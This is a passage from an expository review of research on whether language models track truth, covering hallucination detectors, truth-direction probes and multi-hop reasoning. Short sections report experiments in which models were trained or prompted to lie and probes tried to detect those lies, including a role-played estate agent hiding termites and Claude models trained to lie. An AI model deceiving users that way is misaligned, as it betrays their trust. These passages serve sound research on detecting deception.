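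Haller and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity is only a proxy for resemblance to the training text, but OLMo's training data are public, so they could check the proxy. Across versions of one dataset, perplexity rose as the statements' phrases became rarer in the training data (a correlation of −0.69).

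A probe trained on ordinary statements may fail on altered ones because it wasn't trained on statements like them. Haller and colleagues therefore trained new probes on each altered version and tested them on text altered in the same way. If these probes also score lower, true and false statements have become harder to separate in the hidden states, at least at the layer the probe reads.

For Llama 3.1 8B on simple true-or-false statements, a linear probe, a more powerful non-linear probe and P(True) all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. All three scores fell as perplexity rose, and P(True) fell fastest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly as for the full set, so a correct answer did not indicate a more robust internal signal.

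The individual alterations had very different effects:

- Negation lowered the score of P(True) but not of the retrained probes. That sounds like good news for a representation of truth, but it proves little. Every statement in the negated set contains a negation, so a probe could still read the association between Obama and Chicago and simply learn to reverse its verdict.
- Translation did the most damage for its effect on perplexity, which it barely raised. This is awkward for the claim that resemblance to training text explains the decline, at least if perplexity is the measure of resemblance. A sceptic could answer that the associations are weaker between French words than between English ones.

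The models also differed widely. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as a slope, and a more negative slope means that AUROC falls faster as perplexity rises. On the simple statements, the slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B but only −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B, whose slopes on all four datasets were within about one margin of error of zero. "Brittle" therefore describes the Llama models much better than Gemma 3 4B.

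A defender of truth representations can reply that altered text makes a statement harder for the model to read but leaves its knowledge intact. Someone who doesn't read French can't judge a French sentence about Hawaii, but that doesn't show their knowledge of Hawaii is shallow. A typo may also garble the name a statement depends on. But if reading were the whole problem, we would expect the largest model to do best, and Llama 3.1 70B did worst in the probe results.

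Haller and colleagues chose the layer for each probe using unaltered text, so they would miss a truth signal that moved to another layer when the wording changed. They also tested only layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the last layer and the eighth from last. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, that left more than 40 consecutive layers untested. Hussain and Kantarcioglu took their readings from 60–85% of the way up, most of which falls in that gap, because they found truth easier to read there than in the lower layers. With P(True), which uses the model's output instead of a chosen layer, larger Llama models were slightly more robust than smaller ones. The experiments show that the signal at a given layer depends on wording, but they don't yet show how much of the loss comes from how the probes read it.

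### Cues in the datasets

Familiarity is at least a fact about the model. Some detectors succeed on evidence that has nothing to do with it.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They passed each question through sBERT, a network with 22.7 million weights that turns text into a list of numbers and can store few facts. They then trained a classifier on those numbers to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to LLaMA's hidden states or confidence, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

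Seo and colleagues describe several shortcuts a detector can use to predict a model's errors. If a model is strong on science and weak on history, a detector can predict many of its errors from the topic alone. Questions with two options are easier than open ones, because a guess is right half the time. Some datasets also have incomplete answer keys. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a detector can learn to predict errors on questions of that type.

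On ParaRel, a dataset of simple factual questions, a probe on LLaMA's hidden states scored an AUROC of 0.89, just 0.06 above the classifier given only the question. Seo and colleagues then split the data so that training and test questions came from different topics. The probe fell to 0.70 and the question-only classifier to 0.58, so the gap grew to 0.13. These results support both sides, since most of the probe's high score came from the questions but some of what remained was specific to the model. (Subtracting AUROCs is a rough method, because two high scores leave little room for a gap.) When the researchers told the model to answer in one word, its confidence scored 0.73 on the new topics, slightly better than the probe. Confidence is a single number, while the probe used a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

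In a popular test called RAGTruth, detectors can exploit an even easier shortcut, which is to recognize the type of task. The test contains answers based on supplied documents, with fabrications marked by human annotators, so it offers little evidence about factual recall but a good deal about how researchers evaluate detectors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of RAGTruth's three tasks, writing text from structured data, produced far more fabrications than the others. For LLaMA-2 7B, 86% of responses to that task contained fabrications, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries.

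A rule that flags every response to the data task and nothing else scored 0.71, while ReDeEP, a leading detector that reads the model's internals, scored 0.73. Within the data task, where the rule cannot tell responses apart, ReDeEP scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A simple probe could determine from the hidden state, without error, whether a prompt belonged to the data task, so a detector trained on the whole dataset could use this shortcut.

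When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, the overall scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. The detectors also generally transferred poorly between tasks within RAGTruth. A detector that had learned to recognise fabrication in general should have kept at least part of its advantage.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of the six benchmark datasets they examined put the correct answer and a fabricated one into the same prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the two answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to any model. A detector that reads hidden states can score highly on such a dataset by picking up the same differences in wording.

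They also tested detectors on HaluBench, whose answers they describe as freely written, with no correct answer in the prompt. Methods that needed no labelled examples scored close to chance, while two probes trained on labelled hidden states both scored about 0.91. This is the best result for detectors in the comparison, and the wording of the answers doesn't explain it. The probes may still have relied on shortcuts, because HaluBench mixes questions from several domains, and a check on the wording of answers doesn't rule out the cues in the questions that Seo and colleagues measured. On RAGTruth, none of the 22 methods scored above 0.57.

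### Familiarity as evidence

Defenders of detectors can grant most of this and reply that familiarity is useful evidence. Seo and colleagues cite psychological research in which people, too, judge whether they know something partly by how much comes to mind and how easily. Distrusting a model's answers about obscure people is also sensible, since about 95% of LLaMA's answers about the least-viewed people in Wikidata were wrong. Unassociated errors made up 84% of errors in the full set of queries, so a detector that catches most of them is worth having.

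This is sound engineering advice, but it doesn't show that detectors respond to truth. Showing that requires cases where a statement's familiarity doesn't indicate whether it is true, and Cheang and colleagues found detectors weakest in those cases.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, offer a better reply, because they studied errors about things a model does know. They asked three models each question six times, and counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and unknown if none were. They then put the known questions into new prompts that might cause errors. Some prompts contained three wrong answers to other questions, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. Others told the model to be factual and precise, and gave one worked example. The models then answered 4–24% of the known questions wrong, depending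 on the model and prompt. When told to be factual, Mistral-7B placed the Java Trench in the Pacific, though it had earlier correctly placed it in the Indian Ocean.

Errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer differ from errors of ignorance. Adding a request for accurate answers corrected 9–51% of the first kind but only about 1–3% of the second. Simhi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to sort hidden states into correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. The classifiers were about 50% accurate with the milder prompts and 60–70% accurate with the wrong examples, compared with 33% for guessing.

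Familiarity alone could produce nearly all of this result. With equal numbers in each of the three groups, a classifier that recognised ignorance perfectly and guessed between the other two would reach 67% accuracy.

A further test removed that possibility by using only facts that the model had answered correctly six times out of six. The classifiers still separated correct answers from errors made under misleading prompts clearly better than chance. A classifier trained with one kind of misleading prompt lost only about five percentage points, on average, when tested with another, so it hadn't just learned the wording of a single prompt. Of the results here, this is the hardest to explain by familiarity alone. A sceptic can still object that six correct answers out of six is a coarse test of knowledge. The facts that the model gets wrong under a misleading prompt may be the ones it had stored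 least firmly, and the classifier may be detecting how firmly each fact is stored.

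## The case that models represent truth itself

Some researchers think detectors work because a model's hidden states record whether a statement is true, not just how familiar it looks. These researchers mostly study the truth of statements and look for a truth direction in the hidden states.

Negation is a good, simple test of this view. "Obama was not born in Chicago" is true, but it contains the same strong association between Obama and Chicago as the false sentence "Obama was born in Chicago". A signal for truth would separate the two sentences, which a signal for association alone would not do.

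### The search for a truth direction, 2022–2024

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes an early result from Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Azaria and Mitchell fed a model true and false statements on various topics and trained a small neural network on the model's hidden states to tell them apart. The network classified statements accurately, but it was trained only on affirmative ones and failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated ones.

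Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels, since a probe trained on people's labels may learn what the labellers believe instead of what the model has stored. Their method relies on a logical property of truth. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to one. The method has three steps:

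1. Turn each yes-no question into two texts. "Was Obama born in Honolulu?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No".
2. Run both through the model and save the hidden states. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply read the last word.
3. Fit a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by making this quantity as small as possible on average:

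(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency condition, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises probes that give neither text a low probability. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9, which amount to calling both a statement and its negation true, give 1.45.

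Across five models and ten datasets, this probe averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe on its hidden states stayed accurate at 83.8%. (Most of the other models weren't misled.)

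However, the consistency condition is fairly weak evidence of truth. It can't determine which of the two sides is "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the better result. Other properties, such as whether most people believe a claim about Obama's birthplace, also satisfy the condition because they flip between a claim and its negation.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether a single direction in a model's activations separates true from false statements across unrelated topics. They collected simple statements about the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words, added versions with "not", and used three Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller classified Spanish translations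 as true or false with over 95% accuracy. The two sets share no topic and almost no wording, so dataset cues are unlikely to explain the result.

But the true and false statements in both sets could also differ in how likely their text is. For the Spanish translations, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the log-probability that the 70B model gave the statement. The correlation was −0.89 when "not" was added to the same statements. For example, the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark therefore trained other probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so likelihood alone can't explain how well the truth probes transfer.

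The results also depended on model size. In the 7B model, statements about numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but the direction that separated them for "larger than" statements was the opposite of the one for "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds of statements shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties of their input, possibly including truth.

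To test whether a model uses its truth direction, Marks and Tegmark added that direction to the hidden states at the end of false statements and measured how much this moved the model towards labelling them "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. They computed one direction as the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements about cities, including negated ones, and tested it on statements about Spanish translations. In the 13B model, this direction scored 0.85 for making false statements look true and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction found by logistic regression on the same city statements scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified statements with very similar accuracy. Accurate classification therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe has found the direction the model uses.

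This causal evidence has a weakness, because the direction from likely to unlikely text, which involves no facts, also scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and likelihood almost coincide in the Spanish translations, so this test could hardly distinguish between them. Negated statements would have tested the difference better. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't separate what is true from what people commonly believe, because their statements are uncontroversial.

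### Two directions instead of one

Bürger and colleagues explained why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They approximated the hidden state h of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τg + τpq

Here μ is the average hidden state for the dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction that reverses under negation.

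Going from false to true changes the hidden state by 2(g + q) for affirmative statements and by 2(g − q) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a direction close to g + q. How well that direction separates negated statements depends on

(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

If g and q are equally long, this is zero and the probe performs at chance. If q is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

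The direction q behaves like a signal for association. It scores Obama with Honolulu high and Obama with Toronto low, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Association can't explain g, which gets both affirmative and negated statements right. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it can't itself combine "strongly associated" with "contains a negation" to do this, and the model must have combined them already. This is the best answer so far to the argument that truth probes only detect familiarity.

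A classifier based on g was 93.9% accurate on topics left out of its training data, and it also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or". Bürger and colleagues then had Llama 3 8B play roles such as an estate agent with a reason to hide a termite problem. The classifier distinguished the model's 49 lies from its 55 truthful replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

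One result partly supports the sceptics' view. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the hidden states, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. The hidden states therefore also contain cues that work only within a topic, and a probe trained on a single dataset may pick up those cues instead.

### Which models have a consistent direction

More recent work suggests that only some models have a direction that separates true from false statements even when the statements are negated. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. The probes failed on every topic in both versions of Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four topics in the Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B models, five in Llama 3.1 70B and all six in its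 instruction-tuned version.

Bao and colleagues conclude that earlier failures on negation came mainly from the models, not the probes. In the formula above, g may outweigh q in more capable models. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which only requires beating chance. Haller and colleagues tested altered wording and found no such advantage for probes on larger models.

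A control experiment rules out the objection that the probes construct the direction themselves. Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and trained new probes on statements about animals. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the direction must come from the model's training.

They also took probes trained on single statements and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", again with Llama 3.1 8B. All the probes beat chance, though they did worse with "or" on three topics. In principle, working out whether a pair is true requires evaluating both parts and combining the results, which would be a small piece of reasoning. But a signal that averaged the truth of the two parts would also beat chance, so this result doesn't show that the model applies the logic of "and" and "or".

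### Facts that models encode but don't output

If truth has its own representation, a model could have the right answer internally and still output a wrong one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports that models consistently encode more facts than their outputs express, although the gap varies. In an extreme case, a model encoded an answer perfectly by the study's measure but was very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated attempts. Detectors that rely on resampling would probably miss such an answer.

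A gap between a model's internal states and its outputs can also come from bad calibration, which can make the model look as if it is hiding knowledge. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu et al., 2023) examines why outputs disagree with internal representations of truthfulness, and the results of Burns and colleagues suggest bad calibration as one reason. Their models tended to favour one answer whatever the question, and shifting the threshold so that half the answers came out each way raised accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The probe then added four points, slightly less than this gain.

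### Why predicting text might reward tracking truth

Next-token prediction doesn't require a model to label statements as true or false, so a truth direction needs some explanation. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi and colleagues, 2024) hypothesises that models learn to represent the kinds of author who produced the training text, some truthful and some not. A model that recognises an unreliable author can better predict what that author will write next. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), this account assumes that true and false claims use different vocabulary. If they do, a model could track truthfulness through style alone.

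Ravfogel and colleagues drop that assumption. They assume only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, "the Earth is flat" becomes a more likely continuation.

Their evidence from real text is weak. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, about 2% of the events were labeled "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an event happened, so an accurate report that a minister did not resign would count as "false". The figures show that non-events cluster in articles, which isn't quite the same as false claims clustering.

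The benefit to the model is easier to establish. Ravfogel and colleagues used artificial texts of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. A true text might read "Obama Honolulu Einstein Ulm", with each person followed by their birthplace. In false texts, both birthplaces are random. A model that notices whether the first pair is true knows whether to trust its stored answer for the second. If there are many possible attributes, this reduces its average prediction error by

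H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits, where ρ is the share of true texts. The saving is one bit when half the texts are true but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

### How a truth direction can form

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a model with one attention layer, where each attribute belongs to exactly one subject. Suppose the model has seen Obama paired with Honolulu, Curie with Warsaw and Einstein with Ulm.

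1. The model stores the facts. "Obama" comes to add a push towards predicting "Honolulu", and also to subtract the signal for "Obama" itself.
2. It learns the mirror image for attributes. "Honolulu" adds the signal for "Obama" and subtracts the push towards predicting "Honolulu".
3. Attention averages the contributions of the tokens so far. In "Obama Honolulu", the two sets of contributions cancel. In "Obama Warsaw", they don't, which leaves four separate parts: minus "Obama", plus "Curie", a push towards "Honolulu" and a push away from "Warsaw". If each has length 1, the leftover has length √4 = 2, compared with zero for the true pair.
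4. Normalisation, a standard operation in language models, rescales every hidden state to the same length. Before this step, no linear probe can separate true from false, because the leftovers of false pairs point in many directions. Normalisation then shrinks whatever all the texts have in common, and it does so more for false pairs. If the common part has length 1, it stays at 1 after a true pair but falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45, after a false one. A linear probe can read that difference.
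5. The rescaling also changes the next prediction. After "Einstein", the push towards "Ulm" remains strong if the first pair was true and becomes weak if it was false. The model is therefore confident in its stored fact only when the text has been reliable so far.

(The lengths are simplified for illustration, but the cancellation and rescaling are those in the proof.)

The truth direction forms well after a model memorises the facts. A one-layer model that learned all its weights from data in which 99% of texts were true memorised them in fewer than 1,000 batches. At that point, it gave almost all the probability to the stored answer even after a false pair. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples, and the model's confidence after false pairs fell at about the same time. The delay may be because the direction saves only 0.08 bits. The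 direction appeared later when 99.9% of texts were true and never appeared when all were true, so this model needed some false texts to develop it.

Small models trained on paired English sentences went through the same two phases. In Llama 3 8B, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the right answer to a factual prompt was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false hidden states at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences. These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that Llama's truth direction arises through cancellation and rescaling. Ravfogel and colleagues regard the small model as a proof of concept and think other mechanisms are probably possible.

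If real models do work this way, truth representation and retrieval are compatible explanations, because the truth signal comes from comparing a statement with the stored associations that sceptics emphasise. "True" would also mean only "most frequent in the training data", so a misconception that most texts repeated would be represented as true. The mechanism also needs a stored fact for the comparison, so it can check Obama's birthplace but not the year his birth state joined the Union, unless something else in the model works out that year.

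### A third signal, and results on lying

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a single scale from false to true has no place for statements a model knows nothing about. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion weights on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", used invented names, and their correct label was "neither".

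Standard probes, including the one from Bürger and colleagues, often confidently classified such statements as true or false. They also transferred poorly between the three subjects, and in some settings did worse than just asking the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that reads every token instead of only the last and looks for three separate signals. It transferred better. If truth and falsehood lay on one line, its directions for "true" and "false" would be opposites, but they were not.

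This is a strong objection to the standard probes, but it doesn't refute the claim that models represent truth. The standard probes were trained only on "true" and "false" examples, so a test with a third category was bound to be hard for them. The new probe's "true" direction also affected the models' outputs, and the direction from Bürger and colleagues did so to nearly the same degree. The result therefore supports the view that models represent truth in a more complicated way.

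The "neither" signal is less clearly about truth. An invented city's name would activate the unknown-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found, even before any claim about the city appeared. Statements about real cities whose location the model hasn't learned would be a better test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented names need further validation as a stand-in for missing knowledge.

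Probes have done less well in practical tests of honesty. The Anthropic study *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used five settings in which Claude models make statements that they otherwise treat as false. In some of these, the researchers had trained the model to lie. Further training on honest answers to prompts that encouraged deception improved honesty the most, raising the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Combining this training with a prompt that asked for honesty raised the rate to 65%.

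Asking the model whether a transcript of its own answer contained false statements detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82. Honesty training and prompting raised this to 0.88. Wang and colleagues tried truth probes only for lie detection and dropped them after poor early results with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained the probes on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and tested them on role-play. The probes scored 0.70 with settings close to those that had given 0.96 on Llama 3.3 70B in earlier work. Using only the last token raised the score to 0.82.

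Wang and colleagues advise caution about their negative results because probes might do better with more development. The probes also learned from instructions to be honest or dishonest, so we can infer little from their failure about whether the model represents the truth of plain factual statements. Asking the models directly was more informative. Even models trained to lie often identified their own false statements when asked in a separate context, so they had kept information about what was false and could still use it in their answers.

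## The case that models reason their way to true answers

People who think language models reason believe that models can work out answers they have not stored, such as the year Obama's birth state joined the Union. To show this, they need to find an intermediate result that the model computes on the way to its answer, in this case "Hawaii". They also need to show that the model uses this result, by altering it and checking whether the answer changes to match. Replacing "Hawaii" with "Illinois" inside the model should change the answer from 1959 to 1818.

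Finding "Hawaii" with a probe doesn't show that the model used it to work out the year. The name "Barack Obama" may trigger "Hawaii" along with many other associated words, as "Iron Man" triggered "Ultron" in GPT-2, while the year comes from a memorised sentence.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues made a replacement of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have first identified the state as Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

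Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to have several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore built a replacement model, which imitates Claude's feed-forward layers with 30 million features that more often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features strengthened which others for this one prompt. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

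The replacement model only approximates Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the path in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and made the model output other state capitals. The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to identify the California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, the model output "Sacramento".

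This result is hard to explain without an intermediate step. The prompt doesn't mention California, and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't produce Sacramento. The model must have been applying something like "capital of" to whichever state its activations represented. Other swaps also worked, although places that aren't US states required a stronger intervention.

The pattern-matching account is still partly right, because Lindsey and colleagues' tracing also revealed a shortcut operating alongside the two steps. They get a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples are successes. So the experiment shows that a model can reason through an intermediate fact in a single run, but not that models usually do. Each step is just a look-up, as a critic could point out, but using the output of one look-up as the input of another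 counts as reasoning under the looser definition.

The same method also found intermediate results in tasks other than factual recall. When Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and suppressing those features made other endings more likely. The researchers found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined.

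### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

If models routinely reasoned like this, they would answer most two-step questions whose parts they can answer separately. Suppose a model knows the first fact needed for 90% of the questions in a test, and the second fact needed for 90% of them. If the gaps in its knowledge are independent, it knows both facts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions. (Without independence, the share could be anywhere from 80% to 90%.) If the model always combined the facts it knew, it would score about 81%. If it scores 50% instead, it has failed to combine facts it knows on about 31% of the questions, and probably more if it guessed some of its correct answers.

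Researchers call this shortfall the compositionality gap, and it mainly concerns answers given without a chain of thought. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) credits the term to Press and colleagues (2023), who found the gap in models of up to 175 billion weights.

A model can also score well on two-step questions without reasoning through both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may give the correct answer, "United States", because its training text often mentions Johansson and the United States together, or because the United States is a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions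 whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) conclude from earlier work that when models answer two-step questions correctly without written working, they have usually, but not always, memorised the answers. They add that nobody can reliably search a whole training corpus for such answers, so they used invented facts instead.

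In the main experiment, researchers trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The facts formed 693 chains. For 450 of these, the training data also included the two-step question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts. After training, the models recalled the single facts and could usually answer the new two-step questions if they wrote out the intermediate step, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

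One possible cause is the order in which a model stores its facts. The model passes through its layers once, from bottom to top. If it looks up Russ's spouse in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if order were the only problem and facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in a workable order and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also made Llama 3 8B store marriages in its lower layers and birthplaces in higher ones, but accuracy without written working still didn't improve.

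However, the models did combine invented facts that appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They also often succeeded when only one fact was invented. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. No training text could have linked the invented Kevin to Python's creator, so this is good evidence that models can reason without writing out the steps. Balesni and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the failures alone, because brief extra training on invented facts differs greatly from how models normally learn.

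Karmim and colleagues avoided that difficulty by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Their best models answered 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of questions such as "When was X's friend born?" The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people, who form the exposed group below, and kept the others out of all such text. This is what happened in GPT-2 Small:

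| Text added about the exposed people | Single facts, exposed people | Two-step questions, exposed people | Two-step questions, other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as structured data | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| Combined facts in sentences that name the intermediate person | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Combined facts in sentences that leave the intermediate person out | 83% | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds of combined fact, in sentences and structured data | 99% | 76% | 1% |

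The models never learned to combine facts about people whom the training text described only one fact at a time. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people from the extra text, not a reusable procedure. Even the 76% may be largely recall, since the extra text combined facts about the people that figure covers. Without the extra text, versions with up to 774 million weights did no better, but even the largest is tiny by current standards.

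Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation for this kind of failure. They trained an eight-layer model on artificial facts, plus two-step questions that used only some of those facts. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second-step fact had already been used as the second step of a training question, even if the first-step fact had only appeared alone. But if the second-step fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

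On the Hawaii question, the model identifies "Hawaii" but then can't look up the year. Zhang and colleagues found the intermediate entity in the hidden states at layer 5. Late in training, the answer usually stayed correct when they replaced that state with one for the same entity from a different context. The lookup fails because the upper layers never learn to start from a "Hawaii" that exists only as a hidden state. When a model learns "Hawaii joined the Union in 1959" as a single fact, its lower layers look up the year from the written word "Hawaii", and its upper layers only pass the result to the output.

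Two remedies support this explanation. Accuracy rose substantially when Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the missing facts in hidden-state form. It also rose when they ran the same four layers twice, so that the second step could use the look-up the lower layers had learned. Their account may explain why putting the invented birthplaces into Llama's higher layers didn't help, because those layers had still learned each birthplace from a question that contained the person's name. The account also fits the success with Python, if ordinary training text had often required the model to look up facts about Python from a description of it.

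Models can also fail to combine facts that they don't need to recall. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test that puts every necessary fact in the prompt. The model reads three people's birth years and which of three other people was born in the same year as each, then has to give the birth year of one of the others. Most of the models the researchers trained did no better than the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Balesni and colleagues' models did combine facts from a single prompt, but they had practised on two-step questions, whereas the models in this test had only general training.

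Balesni and colleagues compared larger models' accuracy on real two-step questions with and without written working, and the gap appeared to shrink as model size increased. Memorised answers could account for some of this narrowing. The scientist test in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) suggests that the gap hasn't closed, since a Claude configuration sometimes chose the wrong scientist even though it had learned both relevant facts.

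### Familiar and unfamiliar content

Critics have also tested reasoning by changing details that should not affect a system that derives its answer from the structure of the problem. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) turned maths problems into templates and filled them with new details. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that seemingly superficial changes can reduce accuracy.

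A model that only retrieved answers should fail almost completely on new details, so the size of the drop in accuracy matters. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured this drop on longer texts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each text, replacing names, numbers and dates but preserving the logic. For example, if a sentence says that 14 casualties include nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up.

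All nine models scored lower on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic and the best of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its share of wrong answers grew by more than three-quarters, from 4.3% to 7.7%. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, the models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points.

Familiarity helps, but the models keep most of their ability without it. Part of the loss is unrelated to reasoning, since all nine models also did worse at finding answers stated outright in the fictitious text. GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points on those questions, almost as much as the 8.0 it lost on reasoning questions. Unfamiliar names may make a document harder to read.

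Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether models skip the reasoning and recall the real-world answer. When a model got a reasoning question about a fictitious document wrong, its answer matched the real-world one only 1.0–3.2% of the time. This counts against a crude version of the retrieval view. But the test is easy to pass, because the fictitious text lacks the names that would trigger recall. A model could recall the answer to a question about the real Apollo programme and still reason its way to an answer about an invented one.

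Documents that mixed real and invented details are more informative for this reason. As the researchers replaced more of the details, accuracy fell until about half were new, then partly recovered. It probably fell because stored facts about the remaining real names conflicted with the document. Training a model to write a chain of thought didn't remove the effect of familiarity either. A version of OLMo-3-7B with this training beat the version without it by 15.0 points on the real documents and 12.6 on the fictitious ones.

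### Memorised errors and arithmetic by rules of thumb

A model can both memorise an answer and work one out for the same question. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer model on sums of two four-digit numbers and gave it wrong answers for 5% of them. Every digit of those answers was wrong, so the model could reproduce them only by memorising them.

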